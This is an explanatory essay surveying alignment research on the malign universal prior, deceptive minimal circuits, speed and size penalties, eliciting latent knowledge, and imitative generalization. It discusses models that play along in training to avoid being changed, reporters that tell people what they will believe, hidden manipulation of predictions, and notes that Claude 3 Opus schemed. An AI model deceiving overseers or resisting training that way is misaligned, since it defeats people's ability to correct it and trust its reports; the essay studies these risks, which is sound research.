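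In 2022, Charlie Steiner compared how long a description each hypothesis needs. He expected to show that the prior is not especially malign, but his estimates changed his mind. A direct hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics, the kind of observer, and which of the many similar observers in the universe is the right one. The last part is probably very long. The manipulators' hypothesis has to describe another universe's laws and a rule for reading its output, but then it only has to pick out one observer among those who use the prior. That last description is short if only one person in our universe ever uses the prior, so the prior favours the manipulators' hypothesis, but this advantage disappears if everyone like that person has used it.

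Steiner still considers the result a curiosity. Nobody has a machine that computes the prior, and practical methods, such as gradient descent on a network of fixed size, cannot run the simulations that the manipulation requires.

### Could the manipulators do it?

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later turn malign without extra code for the change, because the change follows from the agents' reasoning, which follows from the laws and starting state of their universe. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The objection does hold for a program that needs extra code to misbehave.

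Xu argues that rival manipulators need not cancel each other out, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight, each could act in 1% of cases and leave the rest to the others. He is less sure that manipulation would justify the computing resources it requires. The prior ignores running time, but the inhabitants would have to use resources that they could use for something else. If predicting another universe depended on the exact details of its history, they might decide not to try.

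The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. If that substitute is broad enough to include the agents' own program, the agents are simulating themselves, and the simulation runs more slowly than their own lives. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment is already in the agents' past.

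Anyone who needs an answer in reasonable time would choose a substitute for the universal prior that favours fast programs, and such a prior gives little weight to programs that simulate whole universes. On nostalgebraist's account, the agents have influence over the universal prior but cannot work out how to use it, while they could understand a practical substitute but would have little influence over it.

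In the comments, one reader replied that manipulation does not require a full simulation. For example, an expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. Nostalgebraist answered that approximations are risky when a system contains a model of itself, because each layer may rely on a cruder approximation than the one above, and small errors can change the outcome completely. The reader pointed to chess programs, which can play well even if they treat moves deep in their search as random. Another participant suspected that the agents could send only random noise through such a loop. Nobody in the exchange had a formal model. The expert example shows that some systems can be steered with partial knowledge, but this may not be true of a prior over all programs.

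Wyeth, a critic of the argument, partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if a sound method of inference gave weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, its users should do so too. His view shifted because Solomonoff's method does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could have come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so a direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. The manipulators' hypothesis can leave out much of that information, because manipulators care only about places where someone makes decisions.

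Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, have plenty of computing power and produce intelligent life fairly early, because late moments can take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes, and might also have to coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. Their hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without interference.

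Readers of the post then argued about the limit on total error. One defended a version of Solomonoff's method that runs only programs below a fixed length and running time. Its total loss exceeds that of any efficient K-bit predictor by at most about K bits. Another replied that a malign program can also have a very low average error and can choose when to be wrong. The limit does permit this, as the 50 badly timed mistakes show. With endless data, the manipulators would eventually lose their influence, because each deliberate mistake reduces their weight, but nobody can compute how much data that would take.

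### Is the fault in the prior or in the question?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, humanity asks a truthful oracle whether its president, looking back in ten years, will approve of going to war with neighbouring aliens or of giving in to them. The oracle calculates that simulations of such moments, which take few resources to run, outnumber the real ones. It works out which choice the simulators probably want and predicts that the president will approve of that one.

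Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake is to ask for the bare probability of an observation. A decision affects far more in the real world than in a brief simulation, so he argues that the user should weight each possibility by what is at stake. He concedes that the argument is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon. But if he is right, a designer who asks the wrong question could get a malign answer even from an honest predictor.

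Abram Demski and John Wentworth argued over a similar point in 2021, in the comments on Demski's essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Alignment researchers often distinguish *outer alignment*, which means choosing a training objective that captures what people want, from *inner alignment*, which means getting a model that pursues that objective. Demski's essay treats malign hypotheses as an inner problem. A rich model space contains some malign models that score very well, and a powerful search keeps only the models with very high scores, so training may return a malign one. Demski's main complaint is that nobody knows how to rule this out.

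Wentworth replied with an example in which a character called Dr Nefarious wants to manipulate people through their predictions of what he will do. A model's prediction is useless unless it depends on what Dr Nefarious does, but that dependence lets him use the prediction to influence whoever relies on it. Improving the search would not help, even though the problem looks like a malign agent inside the model, because nobody has said what a good answer would be.

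Wentworth concluded that the objective, the data and the prior only make sense together. Swapping "true" and "false" in an image classifier's training labels has the same effect as swapping them in the objective, so nobody can tell whether the objective is correct without looking at the data. Once together they express what people want, the best-scoring model is good by definition, and the only remaining inner alignment problem is that an imperfect search may fail to find it.

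Demski accepted that a problem could be both inner and outer, but thought Wentworth was describing a different kind of search. In Wentworth's version, the designer can score every candidate fully. In machine learning, the designer usually lacks some of the information this requires, and the prior and the search method together fill the gap. Demski thought that gap was the natural place to look for malign agents. Wentworth suggested that the uncertainty in a prior might be separable from the part that determines what the objective refers to. Demski liked that distinction, but the two still disagreed about whether solving the outer problem would also remove malign agents from the prior.

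If a malign hypothesis has the most weight, even a perfect search for the most probable hypothesis will return it, so the designer has to change something other than the search.

Tamsin Leake has sketched formulas for a prior that is meant to be benign from the start. It would describe a chatbot's user by their beliefs instead of by a program that reproduces their behaviour. The prior would represent these beliefs as probabilities of statements, and would favour logical consistency among them without requiring it. It would also set expectations for how many bits of information the beliefs contain and how many change each second. Leake hopes that measuring beliefs in this way will avoid the short programs that contain malign agents, but worries that adding rules of inference weighted by their complexity would bring back a prior over programs in another form.

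### What carries over to neural networks

Christiano's comparison of direct and indirect hypotheses does not depend on other universes, because a neural network could also contain a compact procedure for reasoning about its task. A bias towards simplicity would favour that procedure if the network could represent it, together with whatever it has to work out, more simply than a direct solution. Christiano expects that the procedure could be goal-directed, and that a neural network's prior may therefore fail in the same way as Solomonoff's.

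Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a review posted under Xu's essay. She argues that the attack needs only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses framed in terms of the AI's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning power to estimate what civilizations in simple universes would want. She expects it to threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that meets these conditions, including neural networks and systems whose priors penalize running time. Another commenter doubted that such reasoning would prevail, since people seldom let abstract arguments about simulators override their attachment to their families. Kosoy replied that people do go against ordinary intuition when they believe that gods will reward or punish them.

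Steiner, by contrast, thinks the Solomonoff case teaches little about networks. In that prior, agents appear because a long enough simulation of a simple universe eventually produces life, whereas in a network they would appear because goal-directed reasoning helps with the task. This difference is a good reason to set aside the idea that today's networks contain simulated civilizations. It does not answer Kosoy, whose version of the argument requires an AI to reason about such civilizations without simulating them, or Christiano's more modest claim about inner agents with better priors.

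The problem of timing carries over most clearly to neural networks, because the Occam bound also limits only average error and so allows rare mistakes at moments when they are especially harmful. Whether a network's mistakes would fall at those moments is conjecture. For that to happen, an agent inside the network would have to be easier to represent than a direct solution, gradient descent would have to find that agent, and the agent would need aims beyond the task. Measurements of networks' priors have not tested this, because they used tasks such as labelling seven-bit strings, for which a reasoning agent would be far more complicated than a direct solution.

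An inner agent also gains an advantage only if it predicts better than the method that produced it. In the exchange with nostalgebraist, one reader pointed out that a learning method that already made the best possible use of its computing power would leave no room for such an improvement, but that the methods people build usually fall short of this. Something harmless, like the interpreter in Christiano's example, could improve the predictions just as well as an agent with its own aims, and nobody has shown which is easier for a large network to learn.

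## Do penalties on size or running time pick out the intended solution?

Solomonoff's prior takes no account of running time, which is why a program that simulates a whole universe can carry so much weight in it. A designer could instead charge models for the resources they use, by having the search look for the lowest value of

score = training loss + a × (bits needed to write the model down) + b × (steps needed to run it)

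The term with a is a *size penalty*. When a is 1 and the loss is measured in bits, it has the same effect as the description-length prior. The term with b is a *speed penalty*, and a prior that favours models that need little computation is a *speed prior*.

Penalties on size and running time both looked like ways to exclude malign models. A malign model has to do the task as well as the intended model does, and it also has to have its own goal, work out that good behaviour serves that goal, and check whether training is over. These additions should take extra bits to specify and extra steps to run. If the two models have the same training loss, even a small penalty would favour the intended one.

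Xu's point that agents can turn malign without extra code weakens the case for penalizing size. A short planning program with a simple aim can work out the intended behaviour while it runs, whereas a direct solution has to encode that behaviour. Suppose the direct solution takes 10,000 bits and 1,000 steps, and the planner takes 3,000 bits and a million steps. With a size penalty alone (a = 1, b = 0), the planner's penalty is 7,000 bits lower. Adding a penalty of 0.01 bits per step brings the direct solution to 10,010 bits and the planner to 13,000, which favours the direct solution. This is why speed penalties seemed more promising than size penalties.

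### Can the smallest circuit be hostile?

The question is cleanest for Boolean circuits, which are made of gates that each combine yes-or-no values into a new one. A circuit has no loops, so each gate works once per input and the number of gates measures the amount of computation. In the post *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, could be a "daemon", his word for a malign agent.

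He suspected that it could not. If part of the circuit computes whether to predict well and keeps outputting "yes", a smaller circuit could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The smaller circuit would predict just as well and could not switch to "no" later.

A proof would have to show that every circuit containing a daemon has a smaller equivalent. The obvious way is to give a procedure for removing the daemon, but the daemon's reasoning may be mixed in with the rest of the circuit, or even encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure exists. Christiano also thought the answer would have little direct use, since almost all realistic learning methods also have a strong bias towards simplicity, but he hoped that working on the question would produce ideas for harder cases.

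Wei Dai, commenting on the post, pointed out that a wrong aim can save computation. A brain that wants tasty food and friends needs less reasoning than one that works out from scratch how to spread its genes. The smallest circuit that did as well as people in some range of environments might therefore have aims like these, and it would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

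Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of aim. Pursuing the first kind leads to success at the task, as eating leads to offspring and running right led to the coin in CoinRun. With the second kind, success is a means to the aim, as when a model does well in order to survive training. His argument about cutting out reasoning applies only to models with the second kind. He thought the first kind was more likely to arise but easier to deal with, by testing a wide range of situations, because a model with such an aim isn't looking for a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

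In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) then constructed a case in which the smallest circuit does behave deceptively. The case rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks on which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by learning, searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then running it. One such task might be "Classify this image according to this training data". The second assumption is that on at least one task in the set, the policy the circuit finds is deceptive.

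Hubinger joins the n tasks into one. Each run of the joint task starts by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and stays in it to the end. If Vᵢ(c) is the expected score of circuit c on task i, its expected score on the joint task is

V(c) = [V₁(c) + V₂(c) + … + Vₙ(c)] / n

A circuit therefore scores at least B on the joint task exactly when it averages at least B on the original set, so the smallest such circuit is the same for both. That circuit behaves deceptively when the joint task picks the bad task. So if the assumptions hold, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

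The proof uses little algebra, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One commenter noticed that it never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit searches, so it would work for any property of a circuit's behaviour. The assumptions need scrutiny because the fastest search need not return the fastest model. The penalty removes waste from the circuit, but the policy that the circuit finds only has to pass the circuit's own test. If that test favours simple policies, the problem with simplicity recurs in the circuit's choice of policy. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and he left open whether any criterion would make a model apply the same criterion in its own searches.

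Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn, since a circuit that already contained good policies would not have to look for them. Hubinger answered that stored policies need more gates with every added task, while a learner stays the same size however many tasks there are. If storage takes 1,000 gates per task and a learner takes 10 million gates, storage needs fewer gates below 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain lookup table would not be the smallest circuit once there were enough tasks, but still expected the smallest to be a collection of good heuristics that solve the tasks directly, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

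Christiano later called Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but did not give up on speed penalties. In the construction, the bad policy comes from the inner search, so the penalty on the outer search may not be the problem. If penalizing computation were safe and reduced performance only a little, people who knew this would put more trust in forecasts from an inner search that used the same penalty, and training on their judgements would push the model towards such a search. He thought it was totally unclear whether a speed penalty could work in this recursive way.

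### Translating knowledge or predicting belief

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried out penalties on a case where the intended and unintended solutions are both easy to describe. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

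Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly. So the designers attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

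Two reporters do perfectly in training. The *direct translator* finds the facts in the predictor's internal state and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. When the AI finds a trick that people can't see, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator, because it copies the mistake.

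Christiano and colleagues considered improving the training data with labels from people who had planned the tampering themselves and from people with AI assistants. In each case, they could still describe a reporter that fit the labels by simulating a better-informed person, so they turned to penalties on how the reporter works.

They tested each penalty by looking for a possible predictor for which the penalty would select the simulator. One such predictor, however unlikely, was enough to reject a proposal, so the counterexamples below show that a penalty can fail but not how often it would. For simplicity, they treated both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities.

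A size penalty favours the translator when the predictor's variables are close to human concepts. The translator only has to define each human concept in terms of those variables, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the translator can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents the room as physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it may have to define atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can define people. If the gap between the predictor's variables and human concepts is large enough, the simulator is smaller and the penalty favours it instead.

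A speed penalty also seems to favour the translator, which can look up an answer that the simulator has to infer. Here too, a large predictor can reverse the preference. If the simulator needs a billion steps per question, it is faster than a translator that has to visit even one in a thousand of the predictor's 10^13 variables. The penalty could still favour the translator if the training cases included hard enough inference problems, because the simulator would have to do much more work while the translator could reuse reasoning the predictor had already done. But the training cases may not include such problems, or the hardest ones, such as reading an encrypted message, may be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, and left the search for a suitable dataset open.

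Another proposal penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the parts of the predictor it reads. The predictor works out the video last, so the simulator is penalized for all the predictor's computation, whereas the translator can stop once the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place. This favours the translator unless a very competent robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can then answer earlier than the translator by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, but it will miss the theft.

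The translator is also specific to one predictor. It might, for example, tell whether there is a diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, and it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged them. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors, and a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors would count against it. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. That check takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics could be, with the same laws for every atom. Such a predictor can still have an enormous number of variables, which is why simple penalties on size and running time fail.

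The last proposal compares answers across many inputs. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks like a simulator. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of combinations of questions, and answering honestly might then take the least computation. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people. How hard this is depends mostly on the human model, so for a complicated enough predictor it could take less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive.

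Together, the five counterexamples are less damaging than their number suggests, because each penalty makes the simulator's job harder and fails only for some predictors. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. He and his two coauthors also expected a solution to help against malign models, since in both problems an honest solution and a dishonest one have the same loss. However, the vault example makes an important simplification by giving the simulator no aims of its own, so it does not show whether training tends to produce models that have them.

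### Does training favour a model that only plays along?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) imagines three models that all understand exactly what their designers want and behave perfectly in training. One has the designers' aim built in. Another aims to find out what the designers want and do it. The third, a deceptive model, has an unrelated long-term aim and behaves well to avoid being changed by training. If training reliably ends at the solution its biases favour, regardless of the path it takes, which of the three it produces depends on those biases.

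Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way for a model to have the designers' exact aim and several ways for it to point to that aim, but almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to pretend to share theirs. His simplicity argument assumes that these three kinds of model have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their aims. The deceptive model can then have the aim with the shortest description, because it can work out what the designers want while it runs. That extra reasoning also makes it slower. Hubinger guesses that training favors deceptive models by default, though he doesn't know by how much. If the aligned model is 10 bits behind, a modest change to training might be enough, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits might require a new way of training.

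He reaches the same conclusion when the order of learning matters. In that case, a half-trained model has rough aims but has already learned a lot about its training. Correcting those aims takes many small steps, each helping less than the last, whereas making them long-term takes one small change and gives the model a reason to use everything it has learned about what training rewards. Penalties on size and running time hardly affect this argument.

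The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is less confident, estimating about a 25% chance of scheming if people use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of it. He relies on a looser version of the counting argument, in which the many routes to scheming justify giving it substantial weight but no more.

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simplicity advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer also needs the concept of honesty to behave well in training, so it saves only the parameters needed to point to that concept as an aim. Fifty bits are enough to pick out one of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters in a trillion.

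Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple aims help only by freeing parameters for other uses, the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing, then saving 50 parameters is negligible. Under a description-length prior, a 50-bit difference would favour the simpler aim by 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this style of reasoning because the counting argument would also imply that neural networks never generalize. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get the 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions get the other problems wrong. Yet trained networks generalize to new problems. Networks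 that fail to generalize also exist and are often close by in parameter space. In one experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to fit the training data and fail on new data. Their accuracy on new data was near chance, compared with 98.5% after ordinary training.

They blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same objection, using the example of a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is one third if one picks the chord's ends at random, and one half if one picks its distance from the centre at random. The post still treats ignorance as a reason to be uncertain about what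 aims AI systems will have.

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions, while the argument he defends counts the programs that implement them. Suppose programs are strings of 1,000 bits and the data are points on a line. If drawing the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs draw it. If memorizing the points takes 600 bits, only 400 are left to set what happens elsewhere, so there are 2^400 memorizing programs in total. Far more programs therefore draw the line than memorize the points. Counting programs is then another way of stating a simplicity prior, and it correctly predicts generalization.

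The same bookkeeping shows what the disagreement about schemers depends on. Let g be the number of bits needed to point to the intended aim, s the extra bits that scheming needs, and f the share of aims that would lead to scheming. Schemers outnumber intended models when

s + log₂(1/f) < g

If g is 50 bits, as Carlsmith has it, and one aim in a thousand leads to scheming, the inequality holds only if s is below about 40 bits, the length of five typed characters. If the planner is shared, as Hubinger assumes, s is close to zero, because a capable model needs most of that machinery for its ordinary work. Carlsmith thinks that reasoning about when to defect might take additional parameters, and even a few dozen would make the inequality fail.

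Belrose and Pope would object to the calculation because it treats the aim as a separate part that could be replaced without changing the rest of the model. They expect training to produce habits that depend on context, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal. Even an explicit inner objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Generating more plans would yield odd ones, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than clever plots to avoid lawsuits.

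Belrose and Pope also argue that networks' actual biases make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

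That figure looks too low. A language model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain even if each step is shallow, and Claude 3 Opus schemed despite these biases. But its scheming served values related to animal welfare and harmlessness, which also fits badly with the simplicity argument. Carlsmith points out that strong selection for simple aims would predict something like a wish to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in training. He doubts that prediction, and Claude 3 Opus, the one well-known case, supports his doubt.

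### What a penalty costs in performance

Hubinger thinks speed is the only bias that works against deception, but he expects a speed penalty to make models much worse. His evidence is double descent in language models trained to translate. The models varied in the size of their internal representations, and the smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He concludes that real data follow a simplicity prior and that forcing models to be fast therefore makes them generalize badly.

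This evidence covers only one way of applying a penalty, which is to choose the smallest network that fits the training data perfectly. That choice puts us at the peak in test error, but even smaller networks, which fit less well, did better on new data. A mild penalty that accepted some training error might therefore avoid the peak. The experiment also varied the number of parameters, which limits both a network's size and its computation, so it can't distinguish the harm of a speed penalty from that of a crude size penalty.

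An ordinary network does about the same amount of computation on every input, so the limit on its running time is usually a fixed cap. Models that write out their reasoning can take more or fewer steps, and a designer could penalize their average length of reasoning. Hubinger expects that this would discourage deception on easy inputs, where deception only adds work, but not on hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), however, argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent deception that comes from selection for very simple aims. If the remaining deception arises mainly from the order of learning, designers could concentrate on early training, before the model is capable of deceiving them.

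The 2025 and 2026 experiments on simplicity bias, such as those by Teney and colleagues, suggest that a strong size penalty could reduce accuracy on some problems and improve it on others. They compared intended rules with shortcuts or memorization in fairly small networks. They did not include models that only pretended to comply, so they don't show how much performance would have to be given up for protection from scheming. When a shortcut is shorter than the intended rule and fits the data equally well, a stronger size penalty only increases the shortcut's advantage.

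## Can the prior be taken from human judgement?

Penalties on size and running time can select the wrong model because neither quantity measures what the designers want. People can often judge that more directly. Someone who had never seen the labelled stars and moons would still think it odd to tell them apart by the corner of the picture. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed using such judgements as the prior instead of a neural network's default preferences, which he suspects favour malign or misleading models. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). The idea is now also called *imitative generalization*.

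### Searching for a text that people can use

In Barnes's example, the people labelling dog photographs know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds, and no guidebook exists. They have one labelled collection, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. They need labels for a second collection, D*, in which some huskies stand on grass. Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and the other is that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A network may well learn the second rule. The labellers would find the first far more plausible, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

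If D were small, people could study it, work out what each breed looks like and label D* themselves. If D* were too big to label in full, they could label a random sample and train a network to imitate them on the rest. But D may contain billions of examples, so Christiano proposes searching for a background text, Z, that contains the lessons a person would have drawn from D. For the dogs, Z is a guide to the breeds. For forecasting, it might set out a few models of trends, some assumptions and estimates of many quantities.

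The search looks for the text with the highest value of

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every example in D, with x as the picture and y as its label. Prior(Z) is the probability that people give the text before they see D. The other term, f(y | x, Z), is the probability that they would give to label y for picture x if they took the text as true. The procedure has four steps:

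1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Since few people can put a number on a guidebook, they may only have to say which of two texts is more likely.
2. People take a text as true and use it to label pictures, and the network f learns to predict their answers.
3. The search tries out texts and looks for higher scores. People keep supplying judgements about the texts it reaches, so that both models stay accurate there.
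4. People use the best text, Z*, to label a random sample of D*. A last network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest.

Up to a constant, the score is the logarithm of the text's posterior probability under Bayes' rule. Z* is therefore the text that people would find most probable if they could study all of D, although each person considers only one text or one picture at a time. Christiano wants the text to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range of 2 to 3 for a disease's reproduction number. However, *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) remarks that every concrete description of the scheme still seems to return a single best guess.

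The network f learns to predict people's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop f from learning facts about the data by itself. The snow rule could then return without appearing in Z. Christiano replied that f gains nothing from such facts, because its training rewards only agreement with what a person would answer given Z. The score measures how well people answer when they rely on Z, so the snow rule can raise it only if it is written in Z, where people can see it and rate it low. A model that predicted labels and added an explanation would lack this safeguard, since a plausible explanation may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

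### What the network still has to generalize

A network that trains on D and then labels D* has to generalize from dogs on snow to dogs on grass. In imitative generalization, people do this instead, by using the guidebook to label dogs on grass. The final network then trains on a random sample of D*, the same collection it will label, which is the case the Occam bound covers. Anyone who doubts the network's labels can ask people to label more of D* and compare.

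The generalization cannot come entirely from people, because the network's own bias still affects it. One commenter pointed out that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human labels, would almost surely disagree on some inputs. Christiano thinks networks are good enough when they can learn from as many samples as they need of the distribution they will face. But he accepts that the final network would be as vulnerable as any other to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it.

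Rare failures are a more serious gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, imagined a network that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N questions of the same kind, with a 1/(10N) probability of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. For any large N, it has about a 90% chance of finishing training without giving a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees quality only on average and needs some other protection against failures this rare. In his view, the scheme adds a way to tell which answers are good, without which even very thorough testing would be no use on questions that people cannot answer.

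The process could also select a malign model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Rohin Shah's point that a network with an incentive to generalize as people do may still fail to, because it could give human-like answers only as a means to some other aim. Such a network might tell that training is over from something as simple as the date, since later questions never come from exactly the same distribution. Another commenter on Christiano's post worried about using networks to learn the prior at all, because if a network's default prior is malign, an agent inside it would have a reason to tamper with the new prior and make the result look safe. That worry applies only if such agents exist in the networks doing the search, which nobody has shown.

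### When the data overrule the prior

Human judgement of the text enters the score once, through log Prior(Z), while the fit to the data enters once for every example. Suppose people give Z₁, the text with the wolf-like husky, a prior probability of 1/100, and Z₂, the text with the snow rule, 1/10,000. People who use Z₁ give each true label in D a probability of 0.90, and people who use Z₂ give it 0.92. After n examples, the difference between the scores is

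score(Z₁) − score(Z₂) = ln 100 − n × ln(0.92 / 0.90) ≈ 4.605 − 0.02198 × n

At 100 examples the difference is 2.41, so the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of Z₁. The odds are even near 210 examples. At 1,000 the difference is −17.4, and the odds are about 35 million to 1 in favour of the snow text. Z₁ would stay ahead for a million examples only if people favoured it by about 10^9,545 to 1 at the start, which is far stronger than anyone's intuitions about dogs.

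So a human prior can decide between texts that fit equally well, but with enough data, a text that fits even slightly worse will lose even if the prior favours it. A shortcut could easily fit slightly better, because mistakes in the labels can favour it, just as they favoured the human simulator over the direct translator. Barnes raised this problem in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). If the people who labelled D called every wolf-like dog on snow a husky, the snow text could predict their labels better than a correct description of the breed. The search would then have to find a third text that describes the breed correctly and also mentions the labellers' mistake, and finding it would matter more the larger D is. Such a text could fit as well as the shortcut, and the prior would then decide between them.

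### Can a text hold what a network knows?

Finding a good text may be very hard, because a search over words has no gradient to follow. Christiano suggested that people could propose texts, or changes to the current one, while a network learned to imitate their proposals. The search could then adjust the network's compact internal codes for texts instead of the words. The scheme can compete with ordinary training only if finding a good text is nearly as easy as fitting a network to D directly. He was relatively optimistic that researchers could achieve this, unless it turns out to be impossible.

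Some kinds of knowledge are also hard to convey in words. Barnes notes that people learn dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. A blind person who had to label the pictures from text alone would need instructions for detecting edges pixel by pixel. Visual aids could help with dogs, because human vision is so good, but it is less clear what would help with protein folding. On AXRP, she thought it would be horribly inefficient to write out everything learned by AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

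A short text would also limit the quality of the answers. A person with a few pages of background might predict less well than one who had practised on D for years. Christiano therefore wanted to let Z grow to the size of a library, and looked to two existing proposals for helping people use a text too long to read in full. In *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by passing smaller ones to AI assistants. A model then learns to imitate the combined result and becomes the next assistant. Debaters could quote the few passages of Z that bear on a given question. Z wouldn't have to exist in full, because another model could produce each passage on request.

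Some texts would defeat the purpose even if they scored well. Barnes explained on AXRP that one hypothesis that does very well on the training data is to copy the output of a big neural network. People who followed it would generalize exactly as that network does, so the prior has to count against it, and the search has to find a hypothesis that shows people more of what the network has learned. Barnes said that nobody had a version of the scheme that seemed likely to work. She saw the core problem as finding a form for Z that people can understand and that is about as easy to optimize as a large network.

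About a year after his post, Christiano had reached a similar view. A network's weights are already a compressed version of what it learns from D, so he expected Z to be about as large as the weights and to reflect the network's own structure. He had moved away from the idea of a much larger Z that another model produces on request. He acknowledged that this might in some sense only restate the original problem.

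Barnes had already described a possible form for such a Z, a network with written notes on what its parts do. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. If a note said that neuron 327 detected dog ears but the neuron really responded to boats, people who relied on the note would mislabel dogs, and the score would fall. But a note that called a snow detector a husky detector would cause no errors on D, so the prior has to rule it out. Someone who saw that the supposed husky detector responded only to snow, and not to ears, tail or coat, could reject the network as implausible. Barnes compares this with *microscope AI*, in which people study a trained network to learn what it knows and never use the network directly. In this form, imitative generalization can work only to the extent that people can understand a network's internals.

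### Rating a whole library

Even if someone solved the search, people would still have to estimate Prior(Z). *Notes on Learning the Prior* grants that they might be able to use a very large Z, since any one question concerns only a small part of it. Estimating Prior(Z) looks harder, because it depends on the whole text.

If Z is a list of statements, the most direct reading of its prior is the probability that all of them are true. One statement that is certainly false reduces this to zero, and a thousand independent statements with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only about 1 in 23,000. Such small numbers are hard for people to compare correctly because they depend heavily on how the statements are related. A thousand statements with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10^−46 if they are independent, and 0.9 if they are all paraphrases of one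 another. These two values differ by 105 on the scale of the score, a difference that took about 4,800 examples to produce in the husky calculation.

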